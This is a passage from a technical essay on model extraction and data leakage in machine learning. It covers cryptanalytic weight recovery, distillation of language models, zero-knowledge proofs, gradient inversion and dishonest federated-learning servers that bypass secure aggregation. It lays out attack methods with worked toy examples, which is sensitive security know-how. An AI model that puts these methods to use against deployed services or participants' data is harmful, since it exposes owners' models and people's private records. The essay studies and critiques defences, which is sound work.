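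Ito and colleagues' main advance is a way to recover the neurons' signs from bends the attacker has already collected, with no new queries. The earlier method follows the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures how soon a later neuron switches. It needs 100 to 1,000 bends for each neuron, and measurement errors easily disrupt it. The new method relies on the fact that a neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's orientation only on the side where the neuron is active. Across many bends, the angle between the boundary's orientation and the neuron's direction varies more on that side, so comparing the variances on the two sides over about 50 bends usually gives the sign. In a separate test on a wider network, with accurate measurements supplied, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

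The attacker also has to discard candidate neurons that don't exist. In deeper layers, a group of bends from a later layer can look like a single neuron in the layer under attack. The attacker checks each candidate by looking for a bend at another place where that neuron should bend the boundary.

The networks classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each has 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

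| Network | Weights | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 4 hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| digits, 6 hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| clothing, 4 hidden layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| clothing, 6 hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99% of random inputs. After rescaling, each recovered set of hidden-layer weights lay within 0.00001 of the original, which is exact for practical purposes. However, Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise rather than on images, and the neurons the attack missed could matter more on real images than on noise.

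The attacker uses nearly all the queries to collect bends. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries, partly because the attacker has to measure the boundary's orientation with a separate search in each of the 784 input dimensions. At 1,000 queries per second, the smaller networks would take two months and the larger ones more than three years. At Amazon's 2016 price, the smaller attack would cost about $530,000, although anyone with the training data could reproduce the network on a laptop.

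The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any numbers as input. It also assumes that the network computes in high-precision floating-point arithmetic and consists of fully connected ReLU layers. An attacker could not submit arbitrary numbers to a service that accepts only plausible loan applications, and most modern language models do not consist only of fully connected ReLU layers.

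### How far exact extraction reaches

Researchers are already removing some of these assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the architecture of small convolutional networks along with the weights. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and an attacker can use the pattern of zeros to infer the size of the filter and how far it moves at each step. In one test with raw scores, this stage used about 214,000 of the 1.5 million queries that the attack needed anyway. Hiding the architecture from a cache attack therefore gives limited protection if the same service answers unlimited queries.

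Precision is a more serious obstacle. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks work only on small, simple ReLU networks that typically compute in 64 bits, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks that the paper studies. Work on language models has reached a single transformer block (*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision*, 2026), while a large language model has dozens.

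The query counts could still fall a long way. A label from k classes carries at most log₂ k bits (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*), or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. At 32 bits per weight, the smaller networks in the table hold about 433,000 bits, so an attacker would need at least 130,000 labels to recover arbitrary weights. Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries, about 40,000 times as many. No one knows how close an attack can get to the minimum, but an owner shouldn't assume that extraction will always take billions of queries.

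### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker who only wants a working model doesn't need the geometry. In distillation, the attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the original model's architecture, and the copy can have a completely different one.

Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that their weights match. Biswas and colleagues combined partial recovery of the weights with training on labels. When their search for the weights' signs no longer had access to the original weights, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. On two larger networks that classify photographs, the copies reached only 56% and 58% agreement, even though the method had used inside information. They still beat the baseline, plain distillation, on three measures. Distillation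 from labels can evidently do badly when the attacker has few answers or a weak starting point.

Large language models suit distillation much better, because each answer is a long text and the attacker can start from a capable open model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while R1, with 671 billion, solved 79.8%. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error without R1's answers, solved 47%, so most of the improvement presumably came from the answers. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a competitor could use purchased answers in much the same way.

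Anthropic says this has happened to its model Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer.

Distillation has worked on far larger models than weight extraction has. The largest trained network that Ito and colleagues extracted from labels alone has 14,090 weights, and R1 has nearly 50 million times as many. But a distilled copy doesn't contain the original's weights and may differ from it on many inputs. This matters to an attacker who needs to know the original's mistakes, but hardly at all to a rival who wants the abilities of an expensive model.

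### How proofs change the attack

A proof reveals nothing beyond the answer, but it guarantees that the answer is correct. This guarantee can help someone steal the model, because some defences give suspicious customers slightly wrong answers. Wang and Hoang list such defences in an appendix, along with returning less information and detecting unusual query patterns, and say that a company could add them to ezDPS with some effort. They don't discuss the conflict between secretly changing answers and the soundness of the proofs, so what follows is an inference from how the proofs work.

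Suppose the lender suspects that a customer is extracting its model and changes a score from 0.818 to 0.79. It can't prove that the committed weights produced 0.79, because they produced 0.818. The lender can still refuse to answer or slow the customer down, but unlike a service without proofs, it can't mislead the customer without the customer noticing.

The lender could make the change part of the proved computation. Rounding is easy to prove because the rule is public and the circuit only has to apply it. Random noise requires more care, because a lender that could pick the noise freely could also pick the score. The proof would have to show that a fixed formula produced the noise from a committed secret key and the applicant's data, and that the noise stayed within a stated limit. Repeating a query would then give the same noise, so an attacker couldn't average it away. The attacker could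 still ask about many slightly different applicants and average the scores.

Such noise has to be fairly large to protect the weights. If the lender changed each of the four toy scores by up to 0.02, the recovered weights would be off by less than 0.25, so the attacker would still round them to the correct multiples of 0.5. Larger noise would start to reverse decisions for honest applicants near the threshold.

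Proofs could help a thief in two further ways. The thief can use the commitment to check whether the model has changed, which is useful in an attack that takes months and needs every answer to come from the same weights. If anyone can check the proofs, the thief can also buy answers from other customers and confirm that they are genuine. Neither advantage is decisive, because most services are honest and stable enough to be copied without proofs.

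Proving time slows an attacker only if the service proves every answer before releasing it. Even at 0.1 seconds per proof, the speed that South and colleagues reached for a linear regression, proving 5.3 billion answers one after another would take 17 years, and a neural network would need longer. Proving 16 million exchanges with a language model is even less realistic at present. But if proofs are optional, the attacker can collect ordinary answers and request proofs for only a few. Even when every answer is proved, extracting the toy scorer requires only four proofs, which would take less than a second.

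Fixed-point arithmetic probably hinders exact attacks too. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested the 2020 attack against outputs rounded to multiples of 2⁻³¹. The rounding introduced an average relative error of only about one part in ten billion, but the attack failed completely, because it compares outputs at inputs that are extremely close together and the rounding hid the differences. As their title indicates, they don't regard rounding as a free defence, and an attacker could try comparing inputs that are further apart.

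A proof system that keeps 16 binary digits after the point works in steps 32,768 times coarser than 2⁻³¹. It also rounds the inputs and intermediate values, so the flat pieces of the decision boundary break into tiny steps. This violates Ito and colleagues' high-precision assumption, so their attack would probably need changes to work. It would hardly affect distillation, which never measures such small differences. For the toy scorer, the fixed-point scale helped the attacker by showing which weights were possible.

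### Proven explanations

A lender could give a rejected applicant an invented, harmless-sounding reason for the decision. ExpProof, a system published in 2025, lets the owner of a secret model prove that it computed an explanation correctly. ExpProof uses LIME, a method that makes small changes to the applicant's features, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The formula's coefficients show roughly how much each feature affects the predictions for similar applicants.

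These coefficients approximate the gradient of the output with respect to the applicant's features. (This is not the gradient used in training, which concerns the weights.) For the toy scorer, the exact gradient is p(1 − p) × w. The applicant with features (0.5, 1, 1) has a score of 0.5, so a full explanation would contain

0.25 × (2, −1, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.25, 0.125).

Because the attacker knows the score, it can divide the gradient by 0.25 to get all three weights. This applicant's weighted sum is 0, and subtracting the weights' contribution from it gives the offset, −0.5. One proven prediction with a gradient explanation therefore replaces four without explanations, or 1,001 for a logistic scorer with 1,000 features.

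Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that gradients also speed up the extraction of neural networks. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the number of gradient queries their method needs doesn't depend on the number of inputs. When the neuron in the small network from earlier switches, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (6, −3). An attacker who gets one gradient from each side of the kink can therefore find the neuron's direction without measuring any slopes.

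ExpProof's approximate coefficients would give an attacker less precise information, but the lender can't secretly distort an explanation it must prove correct, just as it can't secretly distort a proven prediction. The lender can reduce the leak by proving a coarser explanation. If it reveals only how the three features rank in importance and whether each helped or hurt, there are 6 × 8 = 48 possible explanations, which carry at most 5.6 bits. A rejected applicant would still learn that debt was the main problem.

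## What federated learning reveals: weights to participants, training data through gradients

An attacker who saw only labels needed 5.3 billion queries to extract a trained network with 13,546 weights. A participant in federated learning would receive that network from the server as a file of about 54 kilobytes, at four bytes per weight. P3, the premise that the attacker has no other channel to the model, is therefore false for every participant, and a zero-knowledge proof can't make it true. Each participant also sends the server an update that depends on its private records, and the server can sometimes reconstruct those records from the update.

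### Participants get the weights

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that anyone with full control of a participating device can inspect every message the server sends it, including the weights, in every round the device joins. They can save a copy of the weights with one command, and the server cannot detect this.

A copy from an early round may be of little use because the model is still poor, but a copy from the last round is nearly as good as the finished model. In the earlier example, both banks received an income weight of 2, and the server's new average was 2.1. The banks would probably receive the finished model as well, since most would join to use it.

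The server would still reveal the current weights if it sent the full weights once and after that only the average change. The income weight was 2 and its average change is 0.1, so a bank that had kept the 2 could add them and get 2.1. An update is the difference between two versions of the model, so anyone who has one version and every averaged update since then can compute the current version.

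Unlike a customer of a prediction service, a participant can also run the model on its own computer. It can query the model as often as it likes, see the scores at full precision and compute exact gradients. The owner can't round these outputs, limit the queries or log them.

### When sharing the weights is a leak

McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging to keep data on people's phones, not to hide the model, so showing participants the weights isn't a flaw in the method. A phone that suggests the next word needs the model anyway. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that the final model may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and that someone who fully compromises one of them can read the weights. When a group of hospitals train a classifier together and all plan to use it, each hospital holds the weights with the others' consent, so this isn't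 extraction.

Sharing the weights is a problem when someone wants to keep the model from the participants. The lender might start joint training from a scorer it spent years developing, and want to learn from the partners' data without giving them the scorer. In *NOMAI*, Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026) consider this kind of case. They describe the server as typically a commercial organisation that regards its weights as intellectual property, and they treat secrecy of the weights as the server's goal and secrecy of the data as the participants' goal. Of the seven earlier federated systems they compare with their own, only POSEIDON hides the weights from participants, which it does through encryption. Proofs about updates don't hide the weights either, since the protocol that Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* still gives every participant the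 latest weights in each round.

A contract can forbid partner banks from keeping or reusing the model. That seems a reasonable safeguard among a few regulated banks, which know one another and can go to court, but it would be much weaker for a model sent to a million phones.

### Recovering a record from its gradient

The borrowers face a different risk. Suppose a partner bank trains the toy scorer on one record, an applicant with x = (1, 2, 0) who repaid, so y = 1. The weighted sum is 2 − 2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the score p is 0.3775, and the error p − y is −0.6225. The gradient for the three feature weights is

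−0.6225 × (1, 2, 0) = (−0.6225, −1.245, 0),

and the gradient for the offset is −0.6225. The server divides the first three numbers by the last and gets (1, 2, 0), the applicant's exact features. It also learns that the applicant repaid, because p lies between 0 and 1 and the error can only be negative if y is 1.

Sending new weights instead of a gradient doesn't protect the bank's data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bank would return feature weights of (2.06225, −0.8755, 0.5) and an offset of −0.43775. The server subtracts the weights it sent out, which leaves changes of (0.06225, 0.1245, 0) in the feature weights and 0.06225 in the offset. Dividing the feature changes by the offset change gives (1, 2, 0) again. The server doesn't need to know the learning rate, because it cancels in the division.

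Adding layers to the model does not by itself protect the training data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the same division works on the first layer of many deep networks. If a ReLU neuron in that layer is active on a record, the gradient of its weights equals the gradient of its offset times the record, whatever the later layers do. The division fails only if the neuron is inactive or the gradient of its offset happens to be zero.

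Training on several records at once offers some protection. Suppose the bank adds a second borrower who repaid, with x = (0.5, 1, 1), a score of 0.5 and an error of −0.5. The two gradients add up to (−0.8725, −1.745, −0.5) for the feature weights and −1.1225 for the offset. Dividing the feature gradients by the offset gradient now gives about (0.78, 1.55, 0.45), a blend of the two borrowers' records that matches neither.

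Diana and colleagues think tabular data has seemed less vulnerable than images because a blend of two loan records looks like another loan record, while a blend of two photographs is visibly wrong. With the toy scorer, the server could still detect the blend. A single borrower with the blended features would produce an error of −0.569, but the average error in the update is −0.561, so the update must come from more than one record.

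### Searching for the data behind a gradient

If division gives only a blend, or the first layer has a different structure, the attacker can search for the data. Zhu and colleagues introduced this form of gradient inversion in 2019. As Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) explain in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, the server already has what it needs, namely the weights it sent and the gradient it received. It invents some data, computes the gradient that this data would produce, and adjusts the data to bring the two gradients closer together. In symbols, it looks for the data D′ that minimises

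distance(gradient on D′, observed gradient) + α × r(D′).

The term r(D′) is large for implausible data, such as an image full of random speckles, and α sets how much this counts.

To recover the record (1, 2, 0), the server might start by guessing (1, 1, 0) with y = 1. The squared distance between the two gradients is then 0.87. Raising the second feature to 1.5 reduces the distance to 0.28, and raising it to 2 reduces the distance to zero. On an image classifier, the server does the same with thousands of pixels at a time, using the slope of the distance to decide which way to move each one.

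In 2020, Geiping and colleagues improved the search by comparing the directions of the two gradients and ignoring their lengths. It then worked on larger networks, larger batches and participants that take several training steps before reporting back. Larger batches still make the search harder, though. Diana and colleagues write that for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the quality of the reconstructions falls sharply in batches of more than 256. Other attacks solve equations instead of searching and can recover up to about 200 records exactly, but only if the batch has fewer records than each record has features. They would not work against a bank that trains on 50 loans at a time, with 20 features each.

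### Servers that tamper with the model

That safety depends on an honest server. A server can carry out all the attacks described so far while following the protocol, by studying the updates it receives. A dishonest server can also choose the weights it sends out so that the updates reveal more.

Diana and colleagues use this to separate the records in a large batch. Suppose three borrowers have rescaled incomes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The server sets one neuron to be active for incomes above 0.4 and another for incomes above 0.7. The first neuron's gradient then comes from the borrowers at 0.5 and 0.9, and the second's from the borrower at 0.9 alone. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the borrower at 0.5, whose record the server recovers by division. (The borrower at 0.9 cancels exactly because the server sets the later layers so that it knows how strongly each neuron affects the output,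 and rescales the gradients to match.)

The incomes aren't known in advance, so the server spreads its thresholds over the whole range and in each round subdivides the intervals that still contain records. To tell a single record from a blend, it also changes the last layer at random between rounds, which changes every record's error. This alters the proportions of a blend, but a single record gives the same features both times.

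In the main experiment, one participant trained a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer on 2,048 records from a dataset of US incomes. The attack recovered all 2,048 exactly within 11 rounds and produced no false records. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

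The conditions are fairly demanding. The participant has to accept whatever weights it receives, the network has to be fully connected, and in the main experiment the participant takes a single gradient step on all its records in each round. The first condition probably holds in most deployments, and fully connected networks are common for tabular data, including the kind banks hold.

### Language models and low-rank fine-tuning

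Text can leak in a simpler way, as McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote to their original paper. If a model represents a message by the words that occur in it, the gradient is zero for every word that doesn't occur. The non-zero entries therefore show exactly which words the user typed.

Gradient inversion long seemed to work badly on modern language models, which mix the words together over many layers. An attacker also can't adjust a guessed word gradually, as they could a pixel's brightness, because there is no word halfway between "loan" and "house". To get around this, Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025) combined two kinds of search in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* and recovered up to 92.9% of the private training text.

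Participants who fine-tune a language model together usually don't train all of it. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze the model and train two thin matrices beside some of its layers. A 768 × 768 layer has 589,824 weights, while two matrices of rank 4 have 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144. Participants therefore send the server gradients for only about 1% as many weights, which could leak far less. The low rank does limit an earlier attack called DAGER, which fails when a batch contains more tokens than the rank, usually between 1 and 64.

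Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, got past the limit by assuming a server that tampers with the frozen model as well as the thin matrices. The attack has four steps:

1. The server changes the frozen model so that each position in the text carries very large values in two coordinates of its own.
2. It changes the attention layers, which normally mix tokens together, so that they pass each token on unchanged.
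3. It sets the thin matrices so that each column of one of them picks out a single position. The gradient for that column is then almost exactly a multiple of the token at that position.
4. It removes the known multiple and the large values, and looks up the result in the model's vocabulary.

At rank 4, each layer reveals four tokens, so four layers are enough for a text of 16 tokens. On three of the four models that Sami and colleagues tested, the attack recovered such texts almost perfectly. It recovered 98% to 99.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, depending on the dataset, but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. With larger batches, the server learns which tokens stood at each position but not directly which ones belong to the same text, so the recovered tokens would also be harder to use.

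Dropping the smallest 99% of the gradient entries did not weaken the attack, and neither did adding moderate noise. The attack failed when participants clipped their gradients, capping their size before sending them. Sami and colleagues suggest clipping as a better defence, but they tested it only against an attack that was not designed to account for it. If clipping shrinks every entry by the same factor, it preserves the proportions between them, and a server that allowed for this might still recover the tokens.

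The attack also makes the language model nearly useless, because it can no longer mix its tokens. A participant who looked at the results would notice, but federated training often runs in the background while a phone charges, and the attack needs only one round. A more dependable defence would be to get the frozen model from its original publisher and check it against a published hash, which would prevent the tampering in the first two steps.

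### Secure aggregation with masks that cancel

The server only needs the average of the updates, so the participants can hide the individual ones. Bonawitz and colleagues proposed secure aggregation to do this in 2017. Suppose banks A, B and C want to raise the income weight by 20, 7 and 5 thousandths, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 100.

1. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number. A and B choose 61, A and C choose 35, and B and C choose 90.
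2. In each pair, the bank that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. A sends 20 + 61 + 35 = 116, which becomes 16. B sends 7 − 61 + 90 = 36. C sends 5 − 35 − 90 = −120, which becomes 80.
3. The server adds up 16, 36 and 80 and gets 132, which becomes 32. This is the true total, 20 + 7 + 5, because every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

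The server can't learn anything about A's update from A's message of 16, because some choice of masks would turn any update into 16. Real models need a mask for every weight, so each pair of banks uses its secret to generate a long list of random-looking numbers. If the banks have different numbers of records, each multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it. Practical versions can also handle a limited number of participants going offline partway through.

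Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but participants still receive the new model's weights in the next round, so it does nothing to prevent model extraction.

It also leaves the total visible, and a total of only a few updates hides little. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that a participant can estimate what all the others contributed by subtracting its own share from the global model. In the first example of federated averaging, a bank with 300 records returned an income weight of 2.2 and the new average was 2.1. If that bank knows that its only partner has 100 records, it can compute

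(2.1 − 0.75 × 2.2) / 0.25 = 1.8,

which is exactly what the partner returned. The bank can then try gradient inversion on the partner's update just as a server could. With ten banks, each would learn only the combined update of the other nine.

### Sending different models to different participants

Pasquini and colleagues found a way to bypass secure aggregation, for any number of participants, without breaking the cryptography. The server sends bank A the real model and sends the others a model that always produces an update of zero. B then sends 0 − 61 + 90 = 29, and C sends 0 − 35 − 90 = −125, which becomes 75. A sends 16 as before. The masks still cancel, and the total is 16 + 29 + 75 = 120, which becomes 20. That is A's update, which the server can now invert.

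The server exploits the ReLU to get an update of zero. If a neuron's weights are all zero and its offset is zero or negative, its output is zero for every input, and so is its gradient. In a plain ReLU network, the server only has to do this to the first layer and make sure that no later offset is positive. The toy scorer has no ReLU, so this trick wouldn't zero the update of a bank that trains it.

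MineGrad uses the same idea. The server gives the target its tampered matrices and gives everyone else all-zero matrices, which produce zero gradients. Sami and colleagues recovered every token of the targets' 16-token texts from the aggregate, whether 25 or 100 users took part.

A participant could easily notice that its update is zero everywhere, so Pasquini and colleagues also designed a version that is harder to detect. The server picks a record, trains the model so that two of its weights get a non-zero gradient only when that record is in the batch, and sends this model to the target. In everyone else's version, the gradient for those two weights is always zero, while the rest of the model trains normally. The server can then tell from the total for the two weights whether the target has the record. In tests on an image classifier, the two weights made up 0.0007% of the model. The attack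 detected every record that was present, and its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images. The errors were false alarms, usually from similar images. A server could use such a test to find out whether a certain person has borrowed from bank A.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

The simplest defence is for participants to stop when their update is zero. Secure aggregation then lacks enough participants to remove the masks, so the server learns nothing about the target. This doesn't work against the version of the attack with two weights, because trained networks naturally have many zero gradients.

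Participants can instead check that they all received the same model. In one scheme from Pasquini and colleagues, each participant signs a hash of its model and the server passes the signed hashes to the others. The server can't alter them without invalidating the signatures. This takes an extra round of messages, and the participants must know one another's public keys beforehand. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) sends authentication codes for the model through several intermediate servers, and a participant that receives conflicting codes leaves the training. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that all participants have the same model.

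Pasquini and colleagues' second scheme needs no extra messages. In each pair, both banks compute the mask from their shared secret and the model each received. If A received a different model from B and C, its masks no longer match theirs. Suppose A's masks are 14 and 88 instead of 61 and 35. A then sends 20 + 14 + 88 = 122, which becomes 22, and the total is 22 + 29 + 75 = 126, which becomes 26. The server was trying to isolate A's 20, but it can't recover that from 26 without knowing the masks. This scheme seems better than the first when participants are often offline, as phones are.

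*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that neither scheme prevents an attack in which everyone receives the same tampered model. The attack by Diana and colleagues should in principle still work then. If every bank takes one gradient step, the properly weighted total of their gradients is the gradient on all their records together, so the server is attacking one larger batch. It would recover records without learning which bank each came from. Diana and colleagues leave tests against such protections to future work, so it isn't clear how well the attack would work in practice.

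Participants could also inspect the model for signs of tampering, but *Per-element Secure Aggregation* notes that a participant who receives only part of the model can't check the rest. So splitting the model, which is one way to protect the weights, also makes it easier for a dishonest server to target participants' data.

### One owner with proofs compared with a federated protocol

A lender that trains alone and publishes proofs never has to send its weights to anyone, but it can train only on its own loans. Training alone and federated learning, which are compared below, therefore produce different models.

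The first two rows describe a single owner whose proofs and commitments are sound and properly masked. The last two describe basic federated averaging, with secure aggregation where stated. "Gradients" means the gradients used in training.

| Who | Weights | Gradients | Outputs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (single owner) | sees only a commitment; chosen scores can reveal more | sees none | sees none with a strict proof of training, or a score with a proof of accuracy | sees none; scores may reveal a little |
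| User (single owner) | sees none, but can work out a small model from its outputs | sees none | sees every output it requests | sees none; outputs may reveal memorised records |
| Participant (federated) | receives all of them in each round it joins | has its own; can estimate the others' total by subtraction | can compute any number itself, at full precision | has its own; may infer some of the others', most easily with few participants |
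| Server (federated) | holds all of them | sees each participant's update, or only the total with secure aggregation | can compute any number itself, at full precision | receives none directly; can reconstruct records from updates, especially if it tampers with the model |

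## What zero-knowledge proofs add to federated learning

A federated protocol can include flawless zero-knowledge proofs and still send the model's weights to every participant. The proofs can stop a bank from submitting a harmful update or the server from averaging dishonestly. The other messages in the protocol mostly determine whether anyone can copy the model or reconstruct a bank's records.

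### Proof privacy and protocol privacy

The simulation definition of zero knowledge covers one proof of one statement. If a bank sends its update along with the proof, the update counts as information the server already has, so the definition does not limit what the update reveals.

Privacy of a whole protocol is a wider condition. It concerns everything a party receives from the first round to the last, including models, scores, hashes and proofs. For each party, a simulator S must be able to reproduce all of this from what the party should know anyway:

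everything the party sees ≈ S(its own input, its intended output).

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses a definition of this kind, which compares the real protocol with an ideal one that computes the result and reveals nothing else.

Even the wider condition allows participants to copy the model if it is part of their intended output. The simulator then receives the weights too, so a protocol that gives every bank the weights can still count as private. A lender that wants to keep its scorer from its partners should therefore check the intended outputs before relying on a privacy theorem.

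### Where the weights travel in Veri-CS-FL

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed Veri-CS-FL, in which only participants with promising models upload their weights. The server trains a benchmark model on its own small, clean dataset. Each participant then proves how closely its local model matches the benchmark, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

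The table tracks the weights through the protocol. "In the clear" means the recipient can read the weights, even if encryption protects them from eavesdroppers in transit.

| Stage | What happens | Weights in the clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The server sends the initial model to every participant. | yes |
| Benchmark | The server trains its benchmark and sends it to every participant. | yes |
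| Proof | Each participant trains a local model and sends its similarity score, a hash of its weights and a proof. | no |
| Selection | The server checks the proofs, ranks the scores and notifies the best participants. | no |
| Upload | The chosen participants send their weights, and the server checks them against the earlier hashes. | yes |
| Result | The server averages the weights that match and sends the new model to every participant. | yes |

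In tests with 20 participants, Wang and colleagues got the best accuracy when the server chose only four of them. Each round in that setting involves 20 proofs and 44 complete sets of weights: 20 copies of the benchmark, four uploads and 20 copies of the new model.

The proofs let the 16 participants that the server doesn't choose in each round keep their local weights private, so the server has four individual models to attack with gradient inversion instead of 20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights remain private only "until the client is selected". Their threat model also assumes a trustworthy server, so it doesn't cover a server that studies the uploads.

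As described, the hash has no salt, so the server can test guesses at an unchosen participant's weights. The proofs are small, at 128 bytes for every model size tested, but the largest model had only 4,096 weights.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a participant did any training. Every participant receives the benchmark before it has to prove anything, so one that did no training could submit the benchmark as its own model and prove a perfect similarity of 1. It could also multiply every weight by ten and get the same score, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that participants train honestly and that a separate proof of training guarantees it.

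### Proofs about hidden records next to readable updates

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a group of participants agree on rules and then prove that they followed them. In the basic version, from October 2026, a bank, for example, keeps only its loan records secret. It commits to those records and publishes its update and the number of records. It then proves that the updated model's loss on the records is below an agreed limit, and that the published number, which determines how much its update counts in the average, is correct.

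Suppose the bank from the gradient example, which trained on one applicant, uses this system. The server can still recover the applicant's exact features from the update by division, even though the proof itself reveals nothing about the record. The published record count helps the server, because it confirms that the result is one applicant's features and not a blend of several applicants' features.

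This is consistent with the privacy theorem that George and colleagues prove. Their definition requires that when two private inputs satisfy the same rule and lead to the same public information, no one can tell the resulting proofs apart. In the example, only one applicant leads to the published update, so there is no second input to compare and the guarantee doesn't protect that applicant. They state that keeping individual updates confidential is a separate task that needs another mechanism.

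*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs for evaluation instead of training. The server publishes the global weights and a loss threshold. Each participant computes the model's loss on its own data and, if the loss is below the threshold, proves this without revealing the loss. The server counts the valid proofs. It learns one bit from each participant instead of a precise loss, which limits what it can infer about the data. The protocol doesn't keep the global weights secret, and Commey and colleagues say it doesn't address leaks through training updates.

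They report that a participant takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate a classifier of handwritten digits and generate its proof. But the circuit they tested checks only that a number is below the threshold, not that the number is the model's loss, so a participant with a loss of 3 could enter 0.1 and get a valid proof. The basic version of PoCoFL computes the loss inside the circuit. Its proof took 80 seconds on a 32-thread server, even with four small images, which is probably a better guide to how long the complete check would take.

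### Checking updates that the server can't read

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the updates, so if one bank ruins the model with an enormous update, the server can't tell which bank sent it. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by showing that an update stays within an agreed limit, while masks or encryption keep the update secret. George and colleagues cite several earlier systems that do this, including RoFL and ACORN.

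VFEFL, the system by Cai and colleagues, hides the updates with functional encryption. Each participant encrypts its local model and contributes a share of a key. The combined key reveals only a weighted sum of all the models, whereas an ordinary decryption key would reveal each model in full. Zero-knowledge proofs show that each participant used the correct weighting and supplied a valid key share. Without the check on key shares, a single bad share could prevent the server from decrypting anything.

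The weighting limits each participant's influence. The server trains a baseline model w₀ on clean data, and participant i's model wᵢ counts with the weight

yᵢ = (wᵢ·w₀) / (wᵢ·wᵢ),

or zero if this is negative. If the baseline is (5, 0) and a participant submits (3, 4), then y = 15/25 = 0.6, and the participant contributes 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4). If it submits (30, 40) instead, y falls to 0.06 and the contribution is still (1.8, 2.4). In geometric terms, the contribution is the baseline's projection onto the participant's direction, so it can never be longer than the baseline.

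Cai and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to reconstruct data, and at least two honest participants. If there were only one, the others could subtract their own models from the total and recover that participant's model. The second assumption may not always be enough, however. The server knows every yᵢ, and if the rule gives all participants but one a weight of zero, the total is that participant's model times a known number, so the server can recover the model by dividing. The protocol would still satisfy its privacy definition, because the total is the server's intended output. Decryption also requires a separate search for each of the model's weights, so it takes longer for larger models.

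George and colleagues take a similar approach in an encrypted version of PoCoFL. Three servers each hold part of the decryption key, and decrypting anything requires all three. A bank encrypts its update and proves that each entry, and the update as a whole, is within the size limits. The servers add up the encrypted updates and decrypt only the total. George and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover the secrecy of the updates, which comes from the encryption. Encrypting an update and generating the proofs took a participant about 2.5 seconds.

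### A size check that may reveal the update

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with the masks of secure aggregation. It uses an existing protocol, LZKSA, whose cryptography should resist quantum computers. Each participant proves that its masks will cancel with its partners' masks, that its update is within the size limits, and that the update points in roughly the right direction. The masked update also serves as the commitment.

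The size check, as Liu and colleagues describe it, seems to leak information. Suppose that, measured in thousandths, the limit is 20 and a bank wants to raise the income weight by 7.

1. The bank picks a random number to hide the 7, say −12.
2. The server sends a challenge, 50.
3. The bank answers −12 + 50 × 7 = 338.
4. The server accepts any answer up to (50 + 1) × 20 = 1,020.

A bank with a change of 21 would answer at least 50 × 21 − 20 = 1,030, so the check works. But the server can also recover the change behind an answer of 338 by dividing by 50 and rounding 6.76 to 7. A larger random number would hide the change better, but then an honest bank with a change of 20 could fail the check. A challenge of 40 or less would sometimes let a change of 21 through.

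Liu and colleagues present the protocol as zero-knowledge, and the full version may hide the answer in a way their description omits. If it doesn't, P1 is false for this proof, and a check the designers added for safety would reveal what the masks are meant to hide.

### Proving that the server averaged correctly

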